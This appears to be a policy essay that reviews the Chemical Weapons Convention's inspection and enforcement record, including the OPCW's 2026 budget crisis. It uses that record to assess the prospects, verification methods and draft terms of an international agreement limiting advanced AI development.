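The OPCW has never formally named Russia as the perpetrator of a chemical attack. In 2018 it confirmed Britain's identification of the nerve agent that poisoned the former Russian spy Sergei Skripal and his daughter in Salisbury. In 2020 it found that the Russian opposition leader Alexei Navalny had been exposed to a nerve agent similar to the Novichoks on the convention's schedules but not itself listed. Other governments blamed the Russian state for both poisonings, and it denies involvement. In December 2025 a British public inquiry, which carries more weight than a minister's accusation, concluded that President Vladimir Putin had authorised the Salisbury attack.

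At Ukraine's request, the OPCW analysed samples from the front in its war with Russia and found CS, a tear gas that the Convention bans as a method of warfare. The OPCW did not say who had used it, partly because its team for identifying perpetrators was set up for Syria. In May 2024 the United States accused Russia of using chloropicrin, a choking agent from the First World War. Russia denies this and makes similar accusations against Ukraine.

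The OPCW has made no finding on Sudan. The United States announced in 2025 that Sudan's government had used chemical weapons in 2024, during the civil war, and imposed sanctions. Flatoff (2026) reports in *U.S. Doubles Down on Alleged Sudanese Chemical Weapons Use* that it added more in July 2026, including a ban on flights to and from the United States by Sudan's state-owned airlines. A France 24 investigation also found strong evidence that the army had used chlorine. Sudan set up a national committee, which said it had found no evidence at the places it examined. The American ambassador replied that such a committee was no substitute for independent verification and told Sudan to give the OPCW "unhindered, transparent access". Sudan says it invited American experts to come and look, and that Washington never answered.

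### Why nobody has asked for a challenge inspection

As a member, the United States could seek that access by requesting a challenge inspection, without waiting for Sudan to cooperate. Neither it nor any other member has requested one in 29 years, despite all the accusations.

Governments rarely explain why they haven't requested an inspection, but the incentives against it are fairly plain. The accuser has to give grounds, and its best evidence may come from a spy or an intercepted call that it doesn't want to reveal. The delay and the managed access rules could also let a guilty government get a clean report, which it could then cite to its critics. The accused government could respond by demanding an inspection of the accuser's laboratories. This would be especially awkward for the United States, since its law lets the president refuse one.

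States have usually also had gentler options than a challenge inspection. Britain, Germany and Ukraine each asked the OPCW to help analyse samples from victims in their care or sites on their own territory, which needed no cooperation from Russia. In Syria, the inspectors had a Security Council resolution and a standing team to check the country's declaration. These routes suit an attack that has already happened. They are much less useful against a secret factory in a country that has not yet used its weapons, which is the case challenge inspections were designed for.

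The threat of an inspection did not deter Assad, though it arguably deters other cheats even if nobody carries it out. The longer members go without requesting an inspection, the more the first request will look like a hostile act.

### The budget crisis of 2026

The OPCW now has trouble paying for its ordinary work. On 23 November 2026, its new Director-General, Sabrina Dallafior, told members that it was missing a quarter of its €83 million annual budget, largely because of unpaid American contributions, according to *US arrears leave chemical weapons watchdog facing budget crisis* (Deutsch, 2026). In October, the Russian agency Prime, citing the Washington Post, had reported that the United States had paid only about 20 per cent of its dues for the year (*США выплатили 20% от положенных взносов в ОЗХО, пишет WP*, 2026).

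These figures are consistent. The United States normally owes about 22 per cent of the budget, or some €18 million. If it still owed four fifths of that in November, its debt was about €14.5 million, or roughly 70 per cent of the €20 million or so that was missing.

Sputnik's *禁止化学武器组织总干事：财务陷入困境 可能自12月1日起暂停部分工作* (2026) reported that Dallafior had ordered every branch of the Secretariat to pause operations from 1 December and review its plans for 2027, unless the money arrived first. By 5 December, no one had publicly reported a payment that would lift the pause. The work at risk includes destroying the munitions found in Syria, and the planned rise to 241 industry inspections in 2027 must also be in doubt.

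The American government seems to see some value in the work. In *Washington Reportedly Limits Funding to Key WMD Verification Agencies* (2026), Stricker points out that the State Department had identified these agencies as directly advancing "U.S. national security". But limiting their funding has the same effect on inspections whatever the motive. The Convention takes away a member's vote only when its arrears reach two full years of contributions, so a large contributor can do a lot of damage before it faces any penalty.

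### How much the record is worth

Critics can make a strong case from this record. Most members had no chemical weapons to give up, so joining required little of them. When Syria broke the rules, its only punishment was losing its vote, and Russia's veto blocked anything stronger from the Security Council. The two countries with the largest arsenals missed their deadlines without penalty, and one of them is now withholding money from the inspectors. McBain (2013), in *Syria*, asked what power the Convention had when the United States and Russia had not met their own obligations. Even Erath (2026), who supports the organisation, begins his case for it in *Time To Fund the OPCW* by admitting that chemical weapons have killed thousands of people since 1993.

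Defenders can point out that the declared arsenals have been destroyed. They can also say that the OPCW found Syria's declaration to be false within about a year, kept the case open for a decade, and identified the Syrian air force as having dropped sarin while a permanent member of the Security Council denied it. When Assad fell, the OPCW had a list of open questions and was ready to go in, and the convention legally bound his successors too.

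Syria's return is the weakest part of the defence, because a rebel army, not the OPCW, removed Assad. OPCW inspectors did well at confirming that governments willing to disarm had done so, and quite well at exposing Assad's government, which was not willing. They could not force it to comply, and the members that might have done so disagreed about whether to try.

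## How far does the Convention's membership predict agreements on AI?

Near-universal membership is less unusual than it sounds. The Biological Weapons Convention, which has banned germ weapons since 1975, had 187 members in 2024, only six fewer than the Chemical Weapons Convention. But nobody checks the yearly reports its members are supposed to submit on their laboratories and disease outbreaks.

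*Governing dual-use technologies* (Wasil, Barnett and colleagues, 2024) studied five security agreements for lessons about AI, and its main example of failure was the Biological Weapons Convention. From 1973 to 1991 the Soviet Union, one of three governments with formal responsibility for the treaty, ran a secret programme called Biopreparat. It employed more than 50,000 people and produced anthrax and smallpox, some of it for long-range missiles. Western governments learned its scale from defectors. In 2001 the United States rejected a protocol that would have added checks to the treaty. It worried about trade secrets, and its ambassador said that a country that cheated could still "conceal significant efforts in legitimately undeclared facilities".

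The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty has 191 parties, and inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) carry out about 3,000 verification activities a year at more than 1,300 facilities. But the treaty lets five states keep their nuclear weapons. India, Pakistan and Israel never joined and built nuclear weapons. North Korea joined, announced its withdrawal in 2003 and then tested a bomb.

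The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996 has 187 signatures, 178 ratifications and a worldwide network of sensors, yet it is not in force. It cannot take effect until all 44 states named in the treaty ratify it, and nine have not, including the United States and China. Russia withdrew its ratification in 2023. The Chemical Weapons Convention needed 65 ratifications from any states, so no single government could hold it up.

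All four treaties have between 187 and 193 members or signatories. Members of one destroyed every weapon they had declared, while a leading member of another secretly built a huge arsenal. An AI treaty could attract 190 members and still achieve very little, because most governments will join almost any treaty that requires almost nothing of them.

### What a wider count shows

In *What 80 Years of Arms Control Teaches Us About Military AI*, Wan, Tefera and colleagues looked beyond the famous cases. They sorted 128 agreements from an Uppsala University database, dated 1817 to 2021, by how much oversight each one has. The strongest have independent inspection, others rely only on states' reports about themselves, and weaker ones merely let members raise concerns. The largest group, nearly 40 per cent, has no oversight.

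They also found that agreements with independent verification have become rare. Governments concluded 17 in the 1990s, none in the 2000s and two in the 2010s. One of those two, the New START treaty on American and Russian nuclear weapons, expired in February 2026 with no successor. The Chemical Weapons Convention dates from the 1990s, the decade that produced the most such agreements.

The researchers did this work at a two-day event in April 2026, and their count gives a minor regional pact the same weight as the Convention. A larger problem is that the database contains only agreements that governments concluded, so it can't show how many attempts failed, which is the number a forecaster most needs. Wasil and colleagues' five cases have the same gap, since all five were concluded. Wan and colleagues attribute the good years to "mutual trust at a moment of high mutual vulnerability", which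 is plausible, but a count of treaties by decade doesn't test it.

### Were chemical weapons banned because they were obsolete?

Sceptics often say that governments gave up chemical weapons because they no longer needed them, and that no great power will give up a technology that works. Syria's use of gas after it joined the Convention shows that such weapons still have uses, but it doesn't refute their argument, because the two main possessors had largely decided they could do without them.

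Nuclear arms control shows that great powers will sometimes limit weapons they still value. In 1987 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to scrap their medium-range missiles, which neither side thought obsolete. The START treaty of 1991 then required each of them to phase out more than 4,000 warheads. Each side accepted these limits because its rival was doing the same and inspectors could check. Such agreements can be fragile, and the United States left the 1987 treaty in 2019, citing Russian violations.

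AI is harder to give up than a missile because it also makes money. Dasdan (2025), in *The Tragedy of Productivity*, compares AI with chemical, biological and nuclear weapons on eight dimensions and finds AI the hardest to control on every one. His most convincing argument is about AI's value. An army without chemical weapons can use conventional explosives instead, but AI has no substitute, and the same systems serve the army and the economy. A government that held back would fear falling behind both militarily and economically.

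In response, some people propose banning only superintelligence, which does not yet exist and which they believe nobody could control, while leaving today's AI in use. Miotti (2026), in *We Need an International Treaty to Ban Superintelligence*, argues that no country has an interest in a technology that could overpower its own security forces. If leaders believed this, superintelligence would have less military value than gas. But a leader who expected to keep control of it would race to build it first. Dasdan's argument that racing harms everyone also depends on leaders taking the danger seriously, an assumption he admits is the more tenuous part of his case.

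### The other reasons for joining

The possessor states could destroy their chemical weapons in front of inspectors, but an AI model is a file of numbers, called "weights", which anyone who has it can copy. By mid-2025 developers had trained between 50 and 100 models above the computing limit proposed in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), and had published the weights of many of them. The draft agreement does not provide for recalling these models. A ban on superintelligence would be cheaper than the chemical ban in one way, since there is no arsenal to dismantle at a cost like Russia's. But inspectors could never confirm that every copy of a model had been deleted.

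Nerve gas was not a commercial product, and chemical companies lobbied for the Convention in 1997. The AI industry's position is close to the reverse, because a halt would stop the leading companies from developing the more capable models their investors are paying for. A milder treaty might divide the industry. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, suggest that if governments could check how exported chips are used, they might not need to ban sales to whole countries. Chip makers could then sell more, which would give them a reason to want inspections.

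The prospects for an AI agreement are better on trade. The holdouts have put up with the Convention's mild trade ban, but going without advanced chips would be much harder. TSMC in Taiwan makes about 90 per cent of the most advanced logic chips, and only ASML in the Netherlands makes the machines needed to print them. Under the draft agreement, members' purchases of AI chips would carry a presumption of approval, and non-members' a presumption of denial. A government that wanted modern AI for its hospitals and banks would have a strong reason to join.

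Access to chips could persuade most of the world to join, but this incentive is weakest for the United States and China, the two leading powers, whose membership matters most. The United States leads the coalition that would control the supply. China has a growing chip industry of its own, and Scher and colleagues estimate that smugglers have already brought between 100,000 and a million of Nvidia's H100 chips into the country. Once both countries had agreed for other reasons, chip access might well attract as many members as the Convention has.

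### Can anyone check?

The need for inspection can prevent an agreement even when both sides want one. Coe and Vaynman (2020) argue in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* that monitoring has to reveal enough to show that a state is complying, but not so much that it endangers the state's security. Where no level of monitoring meets both conditions, states keep arming even though they would all be better off if they stopped. The Convention's managed access rules are an attempt to find a level that meets both.

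In *Dual Use Deception*, Vaynman and Volpe (2023) argue that two features of a technology affect how hard it is to control by agreement. The first is how easily an outsider can tell its military uses from its civilian ones, because inspectors need to see more when the two are hard to distinguish. The second is how deeply it is integrated into the economy and the armed forces, because deeper integration means each inspection reveals more about other things. AI presents both problems. A data centre training a medical model looks much like one training a cyberweapon, and it may also hold company secrets and military files.

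*The Manhattan Trap* (2025) concludes that arms control for AI in general is unlikely to succeed. It makes an exception for superintelligence, arguing that its development would look different from most civilian work and that no economy depends on it yet. This seems right for a giant training run but less convincing for research, because the people and chips that might produce a superintelligence are now producing each company's next commercial model.

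Dasdan goes further and calls AI "fundamentally unverifiable", because it is software that people can copy instantly and train in secret. Baker and colleagues disagree. After a literature review and 18 expert interviews, they describe six ways to check on projects that use thousands of high-end chips for months:

- security features built into the chips, which log what they do
- devices that intercept the data passing between chips
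- sensors that measure things such as power use, to see whether the declared work accounts for all the computing
- protected channels for whistleblowers
- interviews with staff
- ordinary intelligence work.

They hold that each layer could in principle verify compliance on its own, so a cheating state would have to defeat all of them. But they say only that states could "eventually" verify compliance this way, and that a determined state could probably get around the three hardware layers until engineers have done much more work. The layers that rely on people are nearly ready, though nobody knows how well they would work against a government that chose loyal staff.

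Much of the disagreement is about what needs checking. Baker and colleagues would look for large clusters of chips, which use a lot of electricity and which few companies can supply. Dasdan treats AI as software and expects better algorithms to make large clusters unnecessary. He also overstates how easy the older treaties are to verify. He calls both chemical and biological weapons "observable", although outsiders failed for years to grasp the scale of a biological programme with 50,000 staff. On present evidence, AI appears to be verifiable, but the means of verifying it are not ready. Dasdan's more serious worry is the one about algorithms, because that problem gets worse with time.

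Fujimoto and Benz (2026), in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*, point out that arms inspectors rely on physical measurements that any trained expert can repeat, such as measurements of the neutrons a warhead gives off. There is no comparable way to measure whether a model is dangerous. Even with a perfect count of chips, inspectors could establish how much computing went into a model and still disagree about what it can do.

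*How Should We “Inspect” Artificial Intelligence?*, another Uppsala study, by Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari, raises two practical problems. The OPCW's procedures from 1997 still largely work because chemical weapons have hardly changed, whereas AI capabilities shift every 6 to 24 months. International inspectors earn $80,000 to $130,000 a year, while a senior engineer at a leading AI company may earn $500,000 to $3 million.

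### What the proposals borrow

*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) proposes a "Compute Pause Button", a system for halting large training runs by controlling the chips. It borrows the Convention's approach of controlling supplies as well as weapons, backed by on-site inspections. Chips are treated like precursor chemicals, since both have many legitimate uses. The system would give every powerful chip an identity at the factory and record each sale. The parallel is limited, however, because a factory uses up a precursor when it makes something, while a chip runs for years and can do a different job every hour. A register therefore shows where a chip is but not what it is doing.

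Scher and colleagues borrow more and set out their terms in treaty language. Their limits count floating-point operations (FLOP), the basic sums that a computer does when it trains a model:

| Size of training run | Rule in the draft |
|---|---|
| Below 10²² FLOP | No approval needed |
| 10²² to 10²⁴ FLOP | Advance report, approval and monitoring |
| Above 10²⁴ FLOP | Banned |

Further training of models that already exist would have a lower ceiling of 10²³ FLOP. The main ban is strict. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model near the front of the field in August 2025, took about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Owners would have to declare any group of chips more powerful than 16 H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, and keep it where inspectors could reach it. Sixteen H100s running at half their top speed do about 1.6 × 10¹⁶ operations a second, so:

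10²² ÷ (1.6 × 10¹⁶) ≈ 630,000 seconds, or about a week

Reaching the banned level would take a hundred times as long, roughly two years. The draft is therefore designed to make a large training run on undeclared chips impractical, though someone could still do a small one.

Better algorithms would undermine this. Scher and colleagues use an estimate that the computing needed for a given ability falls by two-thirds each year. At that rate, work that needs 10²⁴ FLOP today would need only 10²² in a little over four years, and 16 hidden chips could do it in a week. They would therefore also ban research into more efficient training. This goes well beyond the Convention, which forbids developing chemical weapons but leaves chemists free to improve chemistry. The draft also assumes that the models of August 2025 could not do much to advance AI research, an assumption that is weaker now that AI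 does a growing share of that research.

The draft also takes its complaints procedure from the Convention, but gives an accused state 5 days to explain itself instead of 10. A member that wanted to leave would have to give 12 months' notice, rather than the Convention's 90 days, and first hand over or disable its large chip clusters. The draft cites the 1998 American law that implemented the Convention as a precedent for making private companies comply. This is an awkward choice because that law lets the president refuse an inspection.

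The draft's most important change concerns challenge inspections, which go ahead by default under the Convention. Under the draft, each one needs unanimous approval from a council that starts with two members, the United States and China, so either could block an inspection of its own sites. Continuous monitoring of declared data centres and each side's own spying would partly compensate, but the draft still drops the default that made the Convention so bold. Andersson Sundén and colleagues would instead have unusual patterns of computing trigger inspections automatically, so that no government has to make the accusation.

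### Two states, or nearly all of them?

AI computing is concentrated much as chemical weapons were. In a dataset of AI supercomputers that the research group Epoch AI published in 2025, the United States had about 75 per cent of the computing power and China about 15 per cent. The dataset covers only part of the world's AI computing power, and companies have added a great deal since, but it suggests that two governments could put most of the relevant hardware under an agreement.

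An agreement between the United States and China would not be enough on its own. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If both countries paused, the next country might need a couple of years. The chemical weapons ban could tolerate a few holdouts because North Korea's nerve gas does not make everyone else's disarmament pointless. If the people who fear superintelligence are right, one holdout that built it would defeat an AI treaty. Near-universal membership would then matter more for AI than it did for chemical weapons, but the United States and China would have to reach a deal first.

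For autonomous weapons, Wan and colleagues suggest starting instead with the states willing to sign. Their model is the ban on cluster munitions, which 111 states signed after a process in which no state had a veto. The United States, Russia and China did not join, and Russia and Ukraine have both used the weapons since. Such a treaty can make a weapon disreputable, but it would do little about superintelligence if the countries able to build it had not signed.

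Enforcement also depends on the great powers. In *Do We Want an “IAEA for AI”?*, Wasil (2024) points out that the IAEA and the OPCW can investigate violations but rely on the Security Council and individual governments to punish them, as Russia's protection of Syria showed. The draft would let members enforce it themselves, first with sanctions and, as a last resort, with sabotage or military strikes on data centres. The Convention has no comparable provision, and including one in an AI treaty would probably deter some of the small states that readily joined the chemical ban.

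### Where the talks stand

By early December 2026 no treaty limited how powerful an AI system a government or company may build, and the end-of-year deadline in the Global Call for AI Red Lines was a few weeks away. The United Nations agreed in 2025 to create a scientific panel on AI and hold a regular dialogue between governments, but neither can bind anyone. That September an American official told the Security Council that the United States rejected centralised control and global governance of AI by international bodies. Two months earlier China had proposed a new world organisation for cooperation on AI, but not a halt to development. The closest the two countries have come to an arms control agreement on AI is a 2024 statement, with no inspectors to check compliance, that humans rather than AI should decide whether to use nuclear weapons.

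The US government has so far responded to more dangerous models with national measures. After Anthropic held back its Mythos model in April 2026 because it was skilled at cyberattacks, the government set up voluntary reviews of new models and used export controls to keep foreigners from using some of them. Miotti, who campaigns for a ban, conceded in June that there was "minimal appetite in Washington for international cooperation". More than 150 British and Canadian lawmakers wanted binding limits, but neither country leads in AI.

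The prospects for an AI agreement could change faster than the treaty counts suggest. Vaynman argues in a new book, described in New Books Network's *Enemies in Agreement*, that a change of leader or social unrest can open the way to arms control between enemies. Baker and colleagues note that the Cuban missile crisis and the attacks of 11 September 2001 both led to rapid cooperation, and they think a serious AI accident or near miss might do the same. The hardware checks they describe would take years to develop, so governments that waited for such a shock before starting work on them would have to negotiate without them.
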